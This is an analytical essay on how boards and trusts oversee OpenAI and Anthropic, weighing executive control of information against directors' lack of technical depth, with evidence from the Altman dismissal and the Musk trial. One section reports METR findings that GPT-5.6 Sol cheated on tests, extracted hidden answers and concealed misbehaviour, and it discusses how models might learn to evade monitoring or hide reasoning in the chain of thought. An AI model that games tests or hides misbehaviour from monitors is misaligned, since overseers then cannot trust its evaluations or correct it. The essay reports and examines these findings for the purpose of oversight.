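# Technical expertise and information access on the boards and trusts that oversee frontier AI labs

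## Who oversees the frontier labs, and two explanations of why oversight fails

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Each has a board of directors that oversees its executives, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second body (a foundation at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic) responsible for holding the company to a public mission. Critics who think this oversight fails disagree about the cause. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its board learned of the launch from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, a director at the time. Some critics conclude that executives control what directors learn, while others doubt that directors who cannot judge the technology could have made good use of an earlier warning.

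### What directors do and what they can see

As Anthropic describes the usual arrangement, a company's board chooses and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them over their fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty. Companies also tend to pay directors partly in stock, so the usual incentives all favour the stockholders' financial interest.

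Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock-market listing, gives its purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status lets directors consider more than stockholders' interests, but it does not let the public elect, remove or sue them, which Anthropic gave as its reason for adding a trust. Directors of a nonprofit answer for the organisation's mission, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* points out that directors of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings.

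Most of the relevant directors are outside directors, meaning that they are not executives or employees of the company. Companies look for people with other jobs because someone whose pay depends on the chief executive would find it hard to dismiss the chief executive. But outside directors are not at the lab day to day. Vas Narasimhan, one of Anthropic's directors, runs the drug company Novartis. They learn about the lab mostly from board papers and presentations. Executives or their staff write the papers, give the presentations and usually choose which other employees attend, so the board relies mainly on the chief executive for information about the chief executive's own performance.

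Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and most large American companies, accepts this dependence by letting directors rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them. Each director also has a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes connected with the role, but has to suspect something before knowing which records to ask for. An entitlement like this is an information right. Information access is what a director actually receives, how early, in how much detail and through whom, and a director with strong rights can still have poor access.

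Trustees who elect directors are one step further from the lab than the directors are. Anthropic's trustees choose directors and can remove them, but do not vote on whether to release a model. The prospectus also gives them no power to dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the leadership, but if they do not follow that advice, the trustees can only replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. A trustee therefore mainly judges whether directors have pressed hard enough on safety. This requires knowing roughly what the directors knew, and something about what they did with it. Trustees can request information from the company, with exceptions.

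### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the stock when the deal closed, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety practices and model releases across the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says the committee owes its duty to the mission alone. It also points out that directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, although a PBC's directors must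 otherwise balance those interests with others. The campaigners had earlier noted that the Foundation's control is limited because, although it alone can hire the Group's directors, its right to fire them is not exclusive.

The Foundation and Group boards have almost the same members. As of June 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including the chair, Bret Taylor, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them are also directors of the Group except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI committed to moving a second director to a Foundation-only role within a year of the restructuring. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), to its board and the SSC. He is only an observer at the Group.

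OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. It does help with access to information, since a Foundation director who sits on the Group's board has already seen the Group's papers. But it means most of the Foundation's directors have no separate view of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that the Foundation's board members largely defer to Altman.

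Anthropic is a single company, a PBC, with a seven-seat board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) alongside it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes it as a purpose trust, whose trustees must serve a purpose, here the same as the company's, rather than a set of beneficiaries. The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five in 2023. Under the Trust's rules, the serving trustees choose later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and terms last one year.

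The Trust acts through a special share, Class T, which has no economic value and no vote on general business but elects the Class T directors, a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), published after Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, put that majority at four directors of seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more detailed account, in which the Trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, whom it can neither seat nor remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on it, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports. The two counts are consistent if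 the fourth director is a Class T director despite the consent requirement.

Other stockholders elect the remaining three directors, and the seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including those three seats. Vacancies can also shift the balance. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. By early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

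Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no comparable independent mission body as of June 2026. Gioino (2026) counted only three companies that had ever placed such a body over their investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The count appeared that month in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, which reported on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter.

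### Four steps, and where each explanation puts the failure

Four things have to happen in order before oversight can change what a lab does. In an invented example, a lab's testers find that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

1. A sign of trouble reaches the board. This step fails if the finding stays with the testers, or if all the directors get is a slide which says that the model passed.
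2. The board understands the sign. This fails if the finding is there in the papers and no director sees that it undermines the good results on every other page.
3. The board decides to act. This fails if the directors see the problem and wave the release through, perhaps because the chief executive tells them that a competitor is two weeks ahead.
4. The decision holds. This fails if the board orders a delay and then investors, staff or executives make it back down.

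According to the information explanation, lab boards fail at step 1 because executives control what the boards learn. According to the expertise explanation, they fail at step 2 because their members lack technical depth, which is the ability to judge evidence about AI systems and their safety without relying on management's reading of it.

Summaries blur the line between the two steps. In most cases, they can be told apart by imagining an AI safety specialist reading exactly what the directors received, on the day they received it. If the specialist would have been alarmed and the directors were not, the board lacked technical expertise. If the specialist would have seen nothing wrong either, the problem was the information the board received. The information explanation also requires that someone inside the company knew of the danger, because executives cannot withhold something nobody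 at the lab has noticed.

The rule does not work in every case. A specialist might find nothing alarming in a summary but notice that something was missing and ask for the underlying results. Technical depth would then have made up for poor information access, and we could not use the case to decide between the two explanations.

The two explanations also imply that different remedies would work. Suppose a lab gives its safety staff a direct line to a board of non-specialists. If the information explanation is right, the board should now catch problems that it used to miss. If the expertise explanation is right, little should change, because its members could not interpret the extra reports. Appointing specialists would then be the better remedy, even if executives still wrote the board's papers. People who hold either view can accept that the other factor matters. They disagree about which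 shortage, if fixed alone, would have changed the board's conduct.

According to the power explanation, even an informed and expert board fails if others can defeat its decisions, which puts the failure at step 4. OpenAI is the obvious example. Gioino recounts that its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

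An overseer's defeat can be harder to see than that. A supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust, and Fried told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back off when investors strongly dislike their plans. Overseers who back off in advance never make the decision that would have been overturned, so a lack of power at step 4 looks to an outsider like a lack of will at step 3.

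None of the three explanations directly addresses step 3. Directors can be well informed, technically able and secure in their seats and still let the executives do what they want, out of deference or friendship. Transformer's remark about Altman is a complaint of this kind. Directors may also weigh the risk and decide in good faith to support release. An outcome that critics dislike is therefore weak evidence that oversight failed. To tell where it failed, one has to know what information the directors had and how they judged it.

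### Three kinds of expertise

People who call for more expertise on lab boards can mean different things. Machine learning expertise is knowledge of how to build and train the systems. Expertise in safety evaluation is knowledge of how to test them for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and how far to trust a test that finds neither. Experience of running boards includes choosing and dismissing chief executives, chairing committees, and knowing when to insist on a document or hire the board's own lawyer.

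Machine learning and safety evaluation are separate lines of work, and Christiano has done both. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the foundations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluating frontier models, including their abilities that bear on national security. (He was also one of the Trust's first five trustees, so he has served on the mission bodies of both companies.) Many people who are good at one of these jobs have never done the other. A researcher who can improve a training method may have little sense of how easily a test for dangerous behaviour can miss it.

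Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which The Standard says consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Neither sits on it as a machine learning researcher. Narasimhan is hard to classify, though, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and so has long experience weighing evidence that a product is safe. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to frontier models, because the methods for testing them are not as settled as those regulators established for drug trials over decades.

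The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This criticism is a version of the expertise explanation, and appointing people with long records on corporate boards would not address it. Technical depth consists mostly of skill in safety evaluation, with enough knowledge of machine learning to follow the evidence. It does not include board experience, which is more relevant to step 1 because a director who has spent years on audit committees knows how to get documents from reluctant managers.

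## The case that executives control what directors learn

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said that he had been "not consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. Two directors who voted for the dismissal, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have since made this case in more detail. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, had joined the board in 2021, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, in 2018. Both resigned after Altman returned.

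Toner gave her account in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) also reports her explanation of why the board took so long to act: Altman always had an innocent-sounding account of each incident, and it took years of incidents before the four directors who dismissed him stopped believing him. She presented her examples as part of a pattern and said there were others she could not share. The pattern may be real even if one example turns out to be trivial, but outsiders can check only the examples she named.

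McCauley made the same case under oath, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said she had been cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit board in charge of an AI company, but that the arrangement depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

She and several others testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money. The trial ran in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Altman's candour with his board, which was not the subject of the suit, came up because Musk's lawyers used former insiders to attack his credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. Unlike a podcast guest, the witnesses risked prosecution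 if they lied. But Musk's side chose much of what jurors heard, and Musk owns a competitor, xAI.

All the testimony is ambiguous about who "the board" is. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were directors as well as executives, so some board members always knew what the company was doing. When Toner says that the board did not know something, she means the outside directors.

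### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on the podcast, and repeated under oath in a video deposition, that nobody had told the board beforehand. She said she had not been surprised because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, live courtroom updates for The Verge). She took the lack of notice as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

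Two reports of the deposition differ on how Toner found out, but in neither did management tell her. Robertson and colleagues write that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. According to a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first became aware when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both could be true if she heard about the employee's question around the time she saw the screenshots.

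Shivon Zilis, another outside director at the time, supported Toner on this under oath. She said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Zilis left the board in 2023, before the dismissal, so unlike Toner she has no vote to defend. But she has close ties to Musk: she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyers also represented her, and a lawyer for OpenAI mocked her for remembering messages on the stand that she had not remembered in her deposition. However, she sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal, which suggests she bore him no grudge in 2023.

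OpenAI's defenders mostly accept that the outside directors were not told, but dispute whether it mattered. Staff described ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview", and Andrew Mayne, a former employee, has pointed out that developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the dismissal, and his fellow director Larry Summers made a similar case in The Economist in May 2024. They argued that OpenAI had put a new interface on an eight-month-old model as a research project, and that few people expected what followed.

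This is a good answer to the charge that Altman hid a momentous decision. He could not have hidden the launch's importance if he had not foreseen it, and when Zilis called the launch a "massive thing" she was describing how it turned out. It is a weaker answer to Toner's sworn testimony that the silence was normal. Offering a model free to anyone with a web browser is also different from offering it to developers, and a board responsible for a public mission could reasonably have wanted to hear about the free public release even if everyone expected a modest audience.

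How unusual the omission was depends on what else the directors were being told. It looks deliberate or careless if their meetings in the autumn of 2022 covered matters smaller than a public release, but ordinary if the board met rarely and talked mainly about money. The agendas and minutes for those months would be better evidence than further recollections from the people involved.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

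OpenAI set up a Startup Fund to invest in young AI companies. Toner also said that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Filings with the American securities regulator named Altman as the fund's owner. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was the easiest way to start quickly, given the company's unusual structure, and that the arrangement was temporary. By this account, he owned the fund only on paper and had no real financial interest in it.

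That may be true, but it does not answer Toner's complaint. A stopgap that gives a chief executive a conflict of interest is harmless if the outside directors, who should approve such conflicts, have agreed to it. Toner alleges that they did not know. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that a director first heard of the problem by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Neither Toner's claim about what the board knew nor Hagey's account was made under oath.

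Altman and Brockman did disclose another conflict. Before OpenAI considered a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy startup, both had told the board that they had invested in it. Zilis testified that the idea still worried her, and that it "felt super out of left field" to place a major bet on a speculative technology. So executives did not conceal every conflict from the directors, and in this case at least one director raised the kind of doubt that boards are meant to raise.

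### Safety reviews

Toner's most serious allegation is about safety. On the podcast she said, without citing an example, that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about "the small number of formal safety processes that the company did have". As a result, she said, the board could not know how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

One of those processes was the Deployment Safety Board, a group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff who reviewed models before release. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors. Hagey's book and its extract in The Wall Street Journal describe two episodes that fit Toner's complaint.

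In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors at a meeting that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the Deployment Safety Board had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 with users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The outside directors learned of this by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

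Both episodes come from a journalist's reconstruction, which is weaker evidence than testimony. The first is worse for Altman, because he made a specific statement to the board that was false, whether or not he knew it. In the second, Microsoft committed the breach, and the complaint against OpenAI's executives is that they kept quiet about it. But the second supports the information explanation more clearly, because the employee in the corridor evidently knew of the problem and the outside directors did not.

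A third episode comes from the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then sent the model through the review as a precaution. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites a New Yorker account that identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

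Murati's testimony supports the claim that if Altman would tell his own technology chief something untrue about a safety review, directors who relied on him for the same kind of information had reason to check it. The testimony does not prove that he misled the board about safety, though people often cite it as proof. He made the statement to her, not to the directors, and the review went ahead. Her account of Kwon's position also leaves some room for a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon, although her "No" suggests that she did not think there was one.

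Murati's conclusion differed from Toner's. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". But she said her issue with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. She had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify removing him.

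Musk's side called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit boards. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model proved safe, and that it was equally unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Murati testified that she put the model through review, which conflicts with the first assumption. Because Schizer was responding to a hypothetical, his opinion is useful as a standard for judging boards but is not evidence of what Altman did.

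OpenAI's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about it to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. People who accept the information explanation would similarly say that directors do not need to understand a neural network to expect a truthful answer about whether a committee approved it.

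### How the directors found out

OpenAI's board learned enough to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely because other executives gave it information. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman. They brought what Toner has described as evidence of him "lying and being manipulative in different situations". The outside directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and he wrote them a 52-page memo.

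The claim that executives control what directors learn is a little too broad for OpenAI, because its executives did not act as a bloc. The board normally got its information from the chief executive, but his colleagues could go around him when they were unhappy enough to take the risk. By Toner's account, that did not happen until almost a year after the ChatGPT launch. The directors then saw the evidence that Altman's critics had chosen, so executives still controlled what the board learned, though they were different executives with a different aim.

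In her last example, Toner alleges that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that this matches earlier reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The directors were already discussing his removal by then, so the episode cannot explain why they began to distrust him, but it shows another way a chief executive could shape what directors believe. Outside directors seldom see each other between meetings, and the chief executive may speak to each of them more often than they speak to one another.

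### The replies from OpenAI and Altman

OpenAI's own account of the dismissal was close to the board's. In the days afterwards, the company told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the directors, not malfeasance or anything to do with its finances, business, safety or security practices (Fortune, 2023). Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, asked for the reasons before he took the job and then wrote that "the board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", as quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Toner agreed that December that the issue had been trust, according to The Decoder.

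Altman's supporters often treat this as a concession that the directors had no serious grievance. But a board can only have a specific disagreement about safety if it knows what the company is doing about it. If Toner is right that directors could not rely on what Altman told them about the safety processes, the lack of a specific disagreement is roughly what one would expect.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the underlying evidence. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners.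 They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticised the directors for moving fast, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

The summary is the closest thing to an independent judgment on these events, and both sides can use it. It undercuts the belief that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model they had found. It also supports the complaint that the board never properly tested its own evidence, much of which came from colleagues in conflict with Altman. But the findings are about why the directors acted and whether they had to. The summary does not say that Altman had been candid, and it does not mention the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund or the Deployment Safety Board. Zilis testified that her greatest concern in the aftermath was that the firm had not told the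 public what really happened.

When Toner's podcast came out, Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and he repeated the review's finding that safety was not the reason the board had fired Altman. In their Economist article, he and Summers rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming on all relevant issues in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

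This last point is the most direct objection to the information explanation, because it comes from directors who say they were well informed. But their account covers the months after the dismissal, when Altman had good reason to be careful with his board, so it is weak evidence about 2022. Directors are also poorly placed to confirm that nothing has been kept from them. If Toner had trusted the executives, she could have given a similar report the day before ChatGPT launched.

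Testifying under oath in May 2026, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). When Molo put the former directors' accusations to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

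In these general denials, Altman contradicts under oath the sworn testimony of Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever about his overall honesty, but he doesn't give his own version of the particular incidents. A lawyer would probably have advised him to answer this way, so little can be inferred from the lack of detail.

Neither Toner nor McCauley has changed her position. Toner, who now directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was asked on The Verge's Decoder podcast in November 2026 whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again. "Of course," she replied, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), and she added that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that things are in quite a bad way if hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, so she favours different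 structures and the involvement of more people.

That is a broader argument than the one she made in 2024, though she and McCauley had already moved towards it in an Economist article that year. They wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, an honest chief executive would give directors better information but would still have a reason to withhold it. The two people most associated with the information explanation therefore do not seem to think better information alone would have been enough.

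### What the jury decided

The trial did not settle who was telling the truth. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was only advisory, according to DW, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made the final decision to dismiss the case.

A ruling on timeliness depends on when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, enough to sue. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, so the verdict neither clears him nor supports his accusers. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled the question, because the claims were about OpenAI's obligations as a charity. Jurors could have believed all of Toner's deposition and still found for OpenAI.

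### Would a machine learning expert have noticed?

An experienced machine learning researcher serving as an outside director of OpenAI in 2022, with the same papers and meetings as Toner and McCauley, would probably not have known about the ChatGPT launch in advance either. By Toner's account, the directors received nothing about it to interpret. A specialist would have known that GPT-3.5 was already available and might have asked whether a chat product was coming, but so might anyone who followed the company. Advance notice might not have changed much, because OpenAI's own staff, who included some of the best researchers in the field, expected a minor preview, and a researcher on the board would most likely have expected the same.

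Technical knowledge would not have helped directors find out who owned the Startup Fund, which was a question for a lawyer or an auditor.

Toner, whose field is policy, asked for the documents and found that two of the three GPT-4 features lacked approval. A specialist might have seen sooner which features to ask about. But committee approval is a matter of record, and checking it took a director willing to doubt the chief executive's word.

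Even an expert director could not have worked out from a boardroom in California that Microsoft was testing a model in India. A researcher with friends at both companies might have heard about it, which is a real advantage of appointing people from the field. But that access to information comes from knowing people rather than from being able to judge evidence. An outside director did hear about the test from an employee, but only by luck.

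The same is true of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati has plenty of technical expertise, but she discovered the discrepancy by asking a lawyer what he had said. A director could have done the equivalent by comparing planned releases with the Deployment Safety Board's decisions, if somebody had supplied lists of both.

Toner's general complaint about safety processes is different, because a specialist would have had a real advantage. A specialist might have noticed that the account of a review was implausible, for instance because the tests it described would take longer than the time available. Expertise would have mattered even more if Altman's account had been accurate. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even directors with complete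 and truthful information would therefore have had to judge how much passing a slapdash test showed about a model's safety.

The information explanation accounts for these examples much better than its rival does. But the examples come mostly from directors who were not AI specialists, and they are failures that such directors can discover, such as an announcement that never came, an undeclared interest, or an approval that did not exist. If the board's papers also contained a technical warning that nobody in the room understood, it would not be on Toner's list, because she and her colleagues would not have known they had missed it.

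## The case that directors lack technical depth

Supporters of the expertise explanation have no list of incidents comparable to Toner's, so they argue from the kind of evidence that exists about AI systems and from who sits on boards.

Most writers who make this case are discussing ordinary companies. In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, Maciejko, de Jong, Samila and colleagues (2026) describe a "clueless board" that has never had a serious discussion of AI, leaves the subject to its technology chief and sees only "a sanitized two-page update" each quarter. They add that some boards freeze because directors feel they know too little to push back on management. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* sets a higher standard for companies whose growth depends on AI, saying they need enough directors with AI experience to act as "credible challengers to management". Maciejko founded an institute on AI for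 boards, one of the co-authors works for a firm that recruits directors, and McKinsey sells consulting, so these writers would gain if boards took their advice. That is a reason to check their argument, though it may still be right.

OpenAI's founders had a similar complaint about one of their own directors. Elon Musk, who sat on the board until 2018, called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its researchers that children on the internet could do better, according to testimony in Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that jurors also heard that Musk lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Greg Brockman, who described the "stupid" remark, was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had a motive to belittle him. But if he remembered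 it correctly, Musk had seen the model and misjudged where the research was going, even though nobody had withheld information from him.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that includes a result a lay director could easily misread.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the testers give a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. Models tend to succeed less often as the tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as the time the model spends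 running. A model with an 11-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person 11 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up, and the time horizon came to depend on how the testers scored those attempts:

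- METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the attempts gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 40% and its horizon is under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well over 20 hours. If the testers throw out the four cheated tasks, the rate is four in six, or 67%, which also puts the horizon above 20 hours but is based on much less evidence.

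A director who sees only the 11.3-hour score would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is unremarkable. Transformer puts that score roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. The director would not learn that the model had cheated, and might also underestimate it, because when it stole an answer, the test could not show whether it could have solved the problem itself.

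If the same director saw only the 270-hour figure, they would think OpenAI had a model that could do nearly seven weeks of a person's work, and might call for an emergency halt. But the figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Drawing on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, METR judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research.

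The 71-hour figure is very uncertain, though it is tempting because it looks like a compromise. Its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

A specialist shown any one of these numbers would ask how the testers had scored cheating and what results the other scoring rules gave. The answer raises the more important question of whether the model also cheats, and hides it, when doing real work inside OpenAI. METR noted, based partly on incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model had some overt bad tendencies, including concealing misbehaviour.

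METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report this much misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Most lay directors would probably read a fall in recorded misbehaviour as good news, while a specialist would first want to know whether the model had changed or the monitoring had stopped working.

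However, METR published all three figures together and wrote that none was robust. A careful lawyer who read the post would avoid all three mistakes about the time horizon and find the warning about future models. If a director gets a single number on a slide, whoever prepared the slide has left out something important, which is a failure of information. Technical depth would help the director notice the omission and recover from it. The example is therefore stronger evidence that expertise is useful than that a lack of expertise is the main reason boards fail.

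### Questions that a lay director would not ask

Executives can also control what a board learns without concealing anything, if the directors do not know what to ask for. An executive who reported only 11.3 hours would be following METR's standard method. If no director knew that cheating could be scored differently, nobody would ask about it, and a later investigation would find no deception. This is the most serious challenge to the information explanation, because executives' apparent control over the board might mostly be the result of the directors' own ignorance.

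A second example comes from the same METR post. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which would mean penalising the model for what it writes there. A lab that penalised bad intentions in the reasoning might teach the model to stop writing them down while still having them. A director without technical depth would be unlikely to ask whether the lab does this, and might approve if an executive mentioned it, since punishing bad intentions sounds like good discipline.

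Boards usually take questions about AI to the people who run the technology. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025), a survey of board members and executives for the consultancy Deloitte, found that 72% of respondents named the chief information officer or chief technology officer among the managers their boards talk to about AI, while only 12% named the chief risk officer. McKinsey says that only about 15% of boards currently receive AI-related metrics.

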